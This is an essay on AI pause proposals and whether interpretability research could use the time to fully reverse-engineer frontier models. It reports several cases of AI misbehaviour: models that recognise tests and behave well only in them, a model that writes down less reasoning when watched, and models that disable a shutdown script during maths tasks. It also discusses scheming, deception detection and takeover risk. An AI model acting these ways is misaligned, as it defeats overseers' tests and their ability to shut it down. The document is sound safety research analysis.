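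The assistants could still improve during an early pause. Kwa suggests that special training data might make AI better at alignment research without making it less safe, and developers could use the same approach to teach models to design and run sound experiments on circuits. A less capable model may also be able to help with a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. The two models were close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether an assistant from an early pause could help explain a much more powerful model later.

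## How much time do the proposed slowdowns offer, and could interpretability use it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Proposals for longer slowdowns range from a few months to several decades. Most of the people proposing them also want time for other safety work. Even a long pause would help reverse engineering only if researchers had the models, computers and staff to do it.

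### The proposals, from shortest to longest

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work.

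Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because nobody outside saw the original training schedule.

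Pauses this short allow almost no progress on reverse engineering. If 150 researchers each explained one simple circuit per working day, they would finish 4,500 circuits in six weeks, less than 0.1 per cent of the five million assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the sceptics in the 2023 debate, grades plans from A to D by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. In Plan D, the leading company keeps training more capable systems and its safety team can't stop it. In Plan C, a more responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and willing to use most of that lead for safety. Plans A and B depend on governments to secure more time than one company could.

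*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what Greenblatt and a colleague recommend for Plan C. The company would keep improving its AI until it could automate AI research and safety research, and would then pause. Researchers would rely mainly on tests of behaviour. To make those tests trustworthy, they would first look for ways to prevent scheming by experimenting on models that resemble schemers in some respect. A method for reading a model's internal reasoning could help with this, but the plan doesn't depend on one, and it doesn't include a complete account of the model. That is sensible with less than a year available. Greenblatt and his colleague admit that the plan wouldn't make AI very safe, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome.

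Amodei has twice proposed using one or two extra years. In 2025 he argued that limits on chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of that length, part of which they could use for interpretability. He thought this might determine whether a working scanner existed when very powerful AI arrived. If China and the United States reached that point at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

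Amodei's second proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calls for companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says this doesn't mean halting training. The essay lists four uses for the time, which are interpretability, alignment, testing, and better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports.

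Two years might not be enough to develop even a scanner, which could arrive three to nine years after very powerful AI, going by Amodei's 2025 dates. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a ten-year proposal, in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year account in which the United States makes only good choices. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't predict it, and wants it to be a minimum standard for other plans.

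According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers in the scenario first build strong systems for controlling AI. They then use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to produce AIs that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative. They can do this without first explaining a whole model.

The longest proposed slowdowns would last decades. One commenter on the announcement of Plan A favours tight limits on the supply of computing power. Algorithms would keep improving, but much more slowly, and the commenter thinks this could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A describes another option, Plan S, which aims for more than 25 years, as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, propose an international halt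 that might also have to last decades.

| Proposal | Extra time | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | One company |
| The wait Anthropic wants in law | 60 to 90 days per model | The US Congress |
| Plan C | Most of a 1 to 12 month lead | One company |
| Amodei's pacing | One to two years | Companies first, then governments |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Ten years | The United States and China |
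| Limits on computing power | 15 to 30 years | Governments |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | Governments |
| MIRI researchers' halt | Perhaps decades | Governments worldwide |

### What a pause would have to provide

Full reverse engineering needs a model that stays the same long enough for researchers to finish explaining it. Only a halt would keep the model they are studying at the frontier. Under Amodei's pacing, companies would go on training models, and under Plan A, AIs would keep getting better for ten years. Researchers could still choose one model and ignore its successors, but explaining a replaced model wouldn't show whether its replacement was safe.

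Researchers also need access to the weights. Outsiders mostly study smaller models whose weights are public, such as Llama, because leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Under the first step of Amodei's plan, evaluators from groups such as METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, would work inside Anthropic with roughly the same permissions as its own risk-assessment teams. That would be an improvement, but their job would be to check safety practices and report incidents. A project to explain a whole model might involve thousands of people, and giving them all copies of the weights would make theft much easier, which is one of the dangers Anthropic delayed its next model to address. Companies could reduce the risk by running approved experiments on their own computers and sending out only the results.

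How much computing the project needs depends on its goal. Amodei wrote in 2025 that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computing resources, and this is true of work on small networks. But a complete feature dictionary would need far more computation. By the earlier estimate, a billion-entry dictionary for one layer of a trillion-parameter model would take about three times as much computation as training the model. A halt in training would free many suitable computers for this work. But if governments enforced a pause by restricting the supply of chips, interpretability researchers could run short too, unless the rules reserved some chips for safety research.

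Trained people might be scarcer than computers. Interpretability had a few hundred researchers in 2025. The earlier estimate for explaining the features and circuits of a trillion-parameter model was about 28,000 person-years, before any saving from AI labour. That would take 28,000 researchers one year, about 9,300 researchers three years, 2,800 ten years, or 1,400 twenty years.

Recruitment takes time, which makes short pauses even less useful than they appear from those figures. If the field started with 300 people and doubled every year, it would put in 300 + 600 + 1,200 = 2,100 person-years in the first three years, or 7.5 per cent of the total. It would finish partway through the seventh year, when it would employ 19,200 people. A government that expected to want a pause later could therefore help by paying to train researchers now.

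Finally, someone has to decide when the work is done. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by a standard only Anthropic sets. This problem would be worse for a pause meant to allow full reverse engineering, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Leo Gao and his colleagues can think of. In 2025 Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to scan their models, partly because it wasn't clear what the law should require.

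A scanner would be easier to test, by repeating Anthropic's exercise with planted faults. If the searchers found the fault in each of 59 separate trials, we could be 95 per cent confident that they would find at least 95 per cent of faults of the same kind. But a hidden aim that arose by itself in training might be much harder to find than one planted by a researcher, so the result might not apply to it. The test also can't show that an account of a model is complete.

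### Would research advance without new models?

In a 2023 essay against a pause, Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, argued that alignment research would suffer if researchers couldn't work with new models. Researchers learn whether a method works by trying it on real systems. If they have only weak systems, they may spend years on problems that don't arise in stronger ones and miss problems that do.

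Amodei now says much the same about 2023. He writes that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Rodriguez gives the example of Astra, a kind of model that researchers who paused in 2023 would not have had. Safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

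Belrose's argument is stronger for training methods than for reverse engineering. Finding out whether a training method will keep a very capable model honest eventually requires trying it on one. Researchers studying how models compute their answers already have more models than they can explain, so they can continue without more capable ones. ARC, for example, has explained only 5 of the 16 neurons in a network with 432 parameters.

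Researchers have had about seven years to study GPT-2, whose weights have been public and unchanged since 2019. They have explained a few of its circuits and attention heads, but they are still far from a complete account of the model. This suggests that research wouldn't run out of material in a pause, but also that time with a fixed model isn't enough. A well-funded project might do much better, because GPT-2 never had thousands of people working on it and researchers lacked today's tools for most of those years.

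A halt would also deprive researchers of the better AI assistants that new models would provide. Greenblatt and his colleague expect that by the time AI can automate safety research, the main limit will be people's understanding. They think smarter AI wouldn't speed up the research then, because its managers would have to hold it back until people had checked its work. If they are right, a pause at that stage would slow interpretability research only a little. A pause that began earlier, while AI agents were still poor at testing their own explanations, would slow it more.

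A fixed set of models also makes it harder to find out whether an explanation applies to new models. Researchers could partly get around this by explaining one company's model, predicting which circuits they would find in a rival's model they had not yet studied, and then checking. The early comparison of GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 Medium, in which some heads behaved differently, suggests that many such predictions would fail, but the failures would show which parts of an explanation are general.

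### Findings that speed up AI

Understanding a model could help people build a more capable one. There are already small examples. ARC's handmade network was more accurate than the trained one it was based on, and the formula for clock arithmetic predicted slightly better than the network it came from. In a frontier model, Anthropic's verbalizer helped researchers find the cause of the unwanted answers in Russian, and knowing the cause of such a fault also helps developers improve their product.

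None of this is a large gain in capability, and some interpretability work makes models worse. Sparse models, for example, need much more compute. But most methods so far have recovered only fragments of how a model works. A complete account would contain every algorithm the model learned, and engineers might be able to rewrite the important ones to run on far less hardware.

That would be a particular problem in a pause that governments enforced by counting chips. One critic of Plan A warns that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and limits on big data centres would then achieve little. The critic wants penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI. Others in the discussion reply that Plan A already includes measures to slow algorithms, that small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery without much computing power,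 and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The critic has in mind people who are trying to improve AI, but a project to reverse-engineer a frontier model could make the same kind of discovery by accident.

Secrecy would reduce the danger but create other problems. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, objects that all four of Amodei's uses for the extra time produce knowledge that stays inside the company. If a company kept its account of a model secret, outsiders couldn't check it, and the public would have to take the company's word that it had found nothing dangerous. Another commenter on Plan A points out that the agreement might not survive secrecy between governments, because if Washington and Beijing both had a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. A reasonable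 compromise would be to publish evidence about dangerous behaviour and restrict general recipes for efficient models, but researchers often wouldn't know in advance which kind of finding they would make.

Anthropic's 14-day rule already depends on a similar distinction, since it bans capabilities work and allows safety work. Interpretability can count as both, and Tech Trenches notes that the company decides for itself where one ends and the other begins.

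Spillover would shorten the delay gained from a pause. As an invented example, suppose developers were five years from some dangerous level of capability, and a three-year pause produced findings that made AI development 20 per cent faster afterwards. The remaining work would take 5 ÷ 1.2, or about 4.2 years, so the pause would delay that capability by about 2.2 years instead of three. To cancel the delay completely, the findings would have to make development two and a half times as fast, which seems unlikely for the kind of findings interpretability has produced so far.

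### An account of yesterday's model

A pause will probably end before every danger has gone. According to a commenter, Plan A expects the treaty to break down eventually, so it values the delay mainly for letting alignment research get ahead of general AI research. Once developers resume training, a complete account of the old model would explain little directly about the new one. A different architecture could make even the methods out of date.

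Some of the work should carry over, including researchers' software, tests and any general patterns they had found. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues were able to reuse autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of the same model. A pause could therefore end gradually, with developers changing an explained model in small steps and researchers explaining each change before the next. Developers would dislike this because they usually make large improvements by training a new model from scratch, and because rivals outside the agreement would not be bound by it. The approach would also work only if a small change in the weights caused a small change in the explanation, which nobody has shown for a large model.

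### What one, three, ten and twenty years might yield

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to tackling the big problems in AI. Their guess gives a rough idea of what different lengths of pause could achieve. The table's constant rate assumes that the first 1/50 took five years.

| Length of pause | From 1/50, at a constant rate | From 1/50, doubling every two years | From 1/5,000, doubling every two years |
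|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 years | 3.2% | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| 10 years | 6% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 20 years | 10% | Finished after about 11 years | 20% |

If progress keeps doubling, the value of a second decade depends on the starting point. From 1/5,000, twenty years would achieve about thirty times as much as ten. From 1/50, researchers would finish soon after the tenth year. The table doesn't show which column is right, and its goal is less demanding than a full account. What follows is therefore a judgement, not a published forecast. It assumes that researchers have the weights, the computers and a rapidly growing workforce, and that AI assistants do much of the routine work.

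In one year, researchers would probably build better diagnostic tools, test them on many more planted faults, and perhaps fully explain a few more very small networks. They would have almost no chance of fully explaining a frontier model. The year could still matter a great deal if they found a dangerous tendency in an existing model that other tests had missed.

Three years might be enough for researchers to explain almost all of a small language model with a few layers, and for their explanation to pass a strict test. A scanner that catches most planted faults in frontier models also seems possible. The most useful result might be evidence about whether Shah or Wentworth is right, because that much well-funded work on small models should show whether better methods make explanations shorter. Governments could then decide whether a longer pause for this purpose made sense.

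In ten years, a reliable scanner looks more likely than not, since Amodei expected one by 2035 without any pause. Researchers could plausibly finish reverse-engineering a model the size of GPT-2. A full account of a 2026 frontier model would remain unlikely, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance, because it would require at least one new method that works at that scale, plus either thousands of people or very good AI assistants.

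Twenty years might raise that chance to about one in four, though any estimate that far ahead is weak. The field would have time to train a generation of researchers, replace its methods more than once and check its results. More time would not help much if models are as messy as Shah suspects, because even a finished account could be almost as long and complicated as the model itself.

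## Would full reverse engineering be the best use of the extra years?

The people and computers that could reverse-engineer a model during a pause could also do other safety research. Full reverse engineering would be the better choice only if a complete account gave developers something partial understanding couldn't, and that benefit was worth the risk of having an unfinished account when the pause ended. In December 2025, Leo Gao at OpenAI and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published opposing views on this within a week of each other.

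### What a complete account would add

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares full understanding to a debugger. Programmers without one often add lines that print a few values, run the code again and guess what went wrong. Each run gives them a little information, and they can end up with a misleading picture. A debugger lets them stop the program and look inside, and they often find that they had been relying on false assumptions. Gao thinks full understanding would matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question. For example, an honest model and a scheming one might give the same answers in every test but compute them differently.

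His second reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on the next system, or at least anticipate problems. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Gao says many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that people are hoping they last long enough. A commenter on his post adds that partial signals become less useful once developers optimise models against them, whereas full understanding may hold up better.

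The debugger comparison suggests that more understanding is better, but not that researchers need to understand everything, since a debugger that displayed only a third of a program's variables would still expose many faults. The argument about future systems is a better reason to spend a pause on reverse engineering. A complete account of one model may reveal little about its successor, but knowledge of why a safety method works could carry over. Researchers might, however, gain that knowledge by explaining only the parts of the model that the method acts on.

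### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Existing tools also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which often develops over many steps or a long chain of thought (the text a model writes to reason before it answers). By contrast, the circuit for Mary and John explains the choice of a single word. Newer models had also begun to do things that safety researchers had only predicted, such as recognising tests, so the team had real examples to study.

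The team suspects that some tidy structure drives a model's main behaviour, and that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also improves its performance. They think interpretability has succeeded mostly with the tidy part. They can't rule out that time and investment would make the ambitious goal achievable, but they treat it as one bet among several. They are willing to leave the messy part unexplained if they can limit its effects.

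They now start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help very capable AI turn out well. They then choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey suppressed that recognition with steering, which works roughly like this:

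1. Write two prompts that differ mainly in whether the model appears to be in a test.
2. Record the activations for each and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction that stands, approximately, for "this is a test".
3. Run the misalignment tests again, and subtract that direction from the model's activations as it works.
4. Compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.

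With the change, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. A direction from a single pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the field's extensive research on them.

That is a lot to gain from very little understanding, but the 8 per cent is hard to interpret. Steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. The direction might also have included some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case steering could have caused the misbehaviour itself. Google DeepMind doubts this but says researchers have to check for it. A complete account of the model could settle the matter, so even the team's best example of pragmatic work leaves a question that Gao's debugger could help answer.

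A second example needed no access to activations. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. It could disable the shutdown script on its computer, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown had absolute priority, it always complied.

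Palisade, a research group, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with that instruction. Google DeepMind could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals. A fix that always worked on one model sometimes failed on others for unknown reasons, which is the kind of failure Gao warns about.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss models that lie without admitting it. The team still prefers proxy tasks to having no outside test. It spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders rebuild activations, although nobody knew what score would be good enough. It learned far more from comparing autoencoders with linear probes.

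### Could a full account prove that a model isn't deceptive?

Many people want a complete account of a model's workings because a deceptive model could fake its answers far more easily than its internal computation. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer shares Amodei's view that this makes interpretability a path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks interpretability can't meet the standard that this argument sets for behavioural tests either. To prove that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to show that they hadn't missed any, and he asks whether that would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model. If it had a billion features, understanding 99.9 per cent of them would still leave a million unexplained.

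To get round this, a commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception it contained. The reduced model might still be good enough to do research or monitor the original. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model it covers. Nanda added that unexplained information can get through in an explanation, for example in the exact strengths of features, and he shared Greenblatt's worry about how understandable parts might combine. But he mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9 per cent, and thought the idea might well help if they could.

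Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that any current line of human research can offer that against superintelligence. If he is right, people would have to refrain from building it, rely on AI researchers to find better methods, or take the risk. For less powerful systems, he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Developers could read a model's chain of thought, ask many copies of the model the same questions and look for contradictions, and set traps for it. They could also use probes, a simple technique that he told 80,000 Hours he had become "a big convert" to.

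The argument for a pause assumes that developers must rule out hidden aims entirely. That requirement looks too strict for systems short of superintelligence, because a portfolio of methods might make deception difficult and risky enough. It is more reasonable for superintelligence, but if Nanda is right, full reverse engineering wouldn't meet it. Governments could still have good reasons to pause, but they couldn't treat complete reverse engineering as proof that resuming was safe.

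Two things could change this assessment. A commenter who works on controlling untrusted AI expects that future models may reason in activations instead of readable text. That would rule out monitoring models by reading their reasoning, which is one of the easiest safeguards in the portfolio to use, and could make interpretability more valuable. Nanda says he can't predict what a huge number of AIs doing research would achieve, so his pessimism applies mainly to research by people.

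### Segerie's critique

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie considered 20 ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI and rejected most of them.

One of his objections is that there may be no deceptive thought to find. A robot that cleans factories has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still seize it if given the chance. Someone who scanned the model's thoughts would find no such plan. A full account of its computation could in principle show what it would do, but only if researchers thought to ask about that situation.

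He also argues that people would still be in danger even if they understood AI completely. Scientists know how atomic bombs work, but that doesn't make the bombs less dangerous. Many of the AI catastrophes he lists don't involve deception. He would prefer to prevent the problem by keeping models' reasoning in readable English and by slowing AI development, perhaps for a couple of decades. So he wants something like a pause, but wouldn't prioritize interpretability during it.

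The main reply came from a commenter who argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, just as people couldn't have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. The commenter added that designing safe AI would require understanding neural networks. Segerie answered that this reasoning proves too much, and that people have to compare the merits of particular research programmes. The commenter favoured deep problems with surprising phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and interpretability seems to meet those criteria. Another commenter suggested developing mathematical theories of how training shapes a network, then using interpretability to find where the theories fail.

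Segerie and his main critic agreed that too many newcomers were choosing to work on interpretability. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it.

Later events partly support both sides. In 2023 Segerie reported that nobody was publicly known to have used interpretability in leading commercial models. Two years later, Anthropic relied on a model's activations to repair a broken safety test. But Segerie had also predicted that people could usually reach the same goal more easily without interpretability, and the Gemini investigation fits that prediction well. His point about atomic bombs doesn't depend on how well interpretability research goes.

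### From reading a mind to changing it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in "Why not just read the AI's thoughts?" (*If Anyone Builds It*) that reading an AI's thoughts would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Even if an alarm went off whenever a model noticed that its preferences differed from its developers', the developers still wouldn't know how to give it better ones. Their example is hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up an answer. Engineers know that models do this, but they can't find exactly which mechanisms cause it and remove only those.

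Researchers have made a little progress on that example. In a project Google DeepMind describes, researchers found features that seem to show whether a model has learned facts about a person or thing. Changing these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to simple questions. This gives engineers some control over hallucination, but not the precision that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

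Their objection is more serious for a scanner than for a full account. To correct a bad aim, developers would have to notice it, find everything that produces it, change those parts without damaging others, and decide what to put in their place. A scanner helps mainly with noticing, while a full account could also help developers find the right parts and predict the side effects of changing them. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that researchers could even build a new model from the parts they had explained.

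But researchers can't learn from a model's weights what goals it should have, or how to make it keep those goals as it becomes more capable. Another commenter worries that even very successful interpretability, without progress on the rest of alignment, could still leave people with a dangerously misaligned system. If researchers spent a pause only on reverse engineering, they would still have to solve the rest of alignment afterward.

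### Which arguments depend on a short deadline

Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five years. It accepts that people who are confident of having much longer won't share all of its urgency. A ten-year pause would put everyone in that position if they could count on it lasting.

| Argument for pragmatic work | Pause of one to three years | Secure pause of ten years |
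|---|---|---|
| Results must arrive within two to five years | Holds | Mostly disappears |
| New models keep showing new behaviour that is easy to study | Holds if companies only slow down | Fades in a halt, because no new models arrive |
| One more researcher does most good on practical tasks | Holds | Weaker, because the field could grow enough to do both |
| Researchers fool themselves without outside tests | Holds | Holds |
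| Simple methods should come first | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody can prove that they haven't missed something | Holds | Holds unless a new method changes it |

The team says feedback would matter even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because long projects consist of shorter steps. This is a reason not to work for years without checking the results, but full reverse engineering doesn't require that. Gao also wants frequent feedback, but he would count passing stricter tests of faithfulness as progress, while Google DeepMind wants success on a task that someone cares about. A long project could use both measures by explaining a small model well enough to pass a strict test, then using the explanation to predict a failure that nobody has seen.

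The team's more specific rules fit a long pause less well. Its researchers usually explore an idea for two weeks, then look for a proxy task. If they can't find one, they should extend the exploration at most once, so they would normally drop the idea after about four weeks. The team allows more time for some subjects, such as new model designs. Even so, the rule might have ended work on modular multiplication, which researchers couldn't explain until they tried a different mathematical tool. It might equally have led them to try that tool sooner.

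One critic of the team's post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for, let alone any use within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team still thinks the field does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. A pause could change that, since governments would probably fund work with visible results.

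Another commenter draws the opposite conclusion from short timelines, arguing that if there isn't enough time to do the work properly, more researchers should consider campaigning for extra time. Supporters of a pause are trying to extend the deadline, which pragmatic researchers mostly take as given.

A ten-year pause might end early, however. Suppose it had a 15 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting three years (0.85³), but only a 20 per cent chance of lasting ten (0.85¹⁰). If researchers had a 10 per cent chance of fully explaining a frontier model in ten uninterrupted years, their overall chance of success would be about 2 per cent. Work that produces useful results every year would lose much less if the pause ended early.

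### Two other uses for the years

Developers could train models to be interpretable from the start instead of explaining existing ones. Weight-sparse models are one attempt, though Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. Segerie prefers cognitive emulation, which would combine several weaker language models into a more capable system. The models would pass messages in plain English, so people could read the steps between a question and its answer. He admits that the messages could contain hidden meanings and that the system would probably be extremely hard to build.

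By the end of a three-year pause, this work might have produced small models that people could largely understand, or systems that do a few tasks in readable steps. Developers could use these where a weaker model is good enough, but they would still have frontier models they couldn't explain.

Researchers could also try to formally prove how a model behaves, or use heuristic methods to estimate how likely it is to fail. An unfinished proof guarantees nothing, so if the pause ended early, researchers could have proofs about tiny networks but none about the models in use. A rough estimate of how often a model fails would be more useful, if researchers could produce one for a large model. ARC has not yet produced such estimates even for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

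A mathematician's question under Gao's post suggests that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of a model's possible inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. They could then guarantee how the model behaves on, say, ordinary programming questions, but they would also need a reliable way to tell when a new prompt falls outside that region. An attacker would look for prompts near its edge.

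| Use of the years | If the pause ended after three years | If it lasted ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | Better tests and monitors for existing models | Steady improvement, but no complete account |
| Full reverse engineering | Perhaps a small language model almost fully explained | A small chance of explaining a frontier model |
| Models that are interpretable from the start | Weak but largely readable models | Possibly a safer replacement, if costs fall a great deal |
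| Formal or heuristic guarantees | Proofs or estimates for very small networks | Possibly guarantees for limited kinds of input |

If the length of the pause is uncertain, it would make sense to put most of the early effort into pragmatic work and protect a smaller budget for the other three. All three would begin with small models that people can fully understand, so a government could fund complete explanations of such models for several years before it had to choose among the three.
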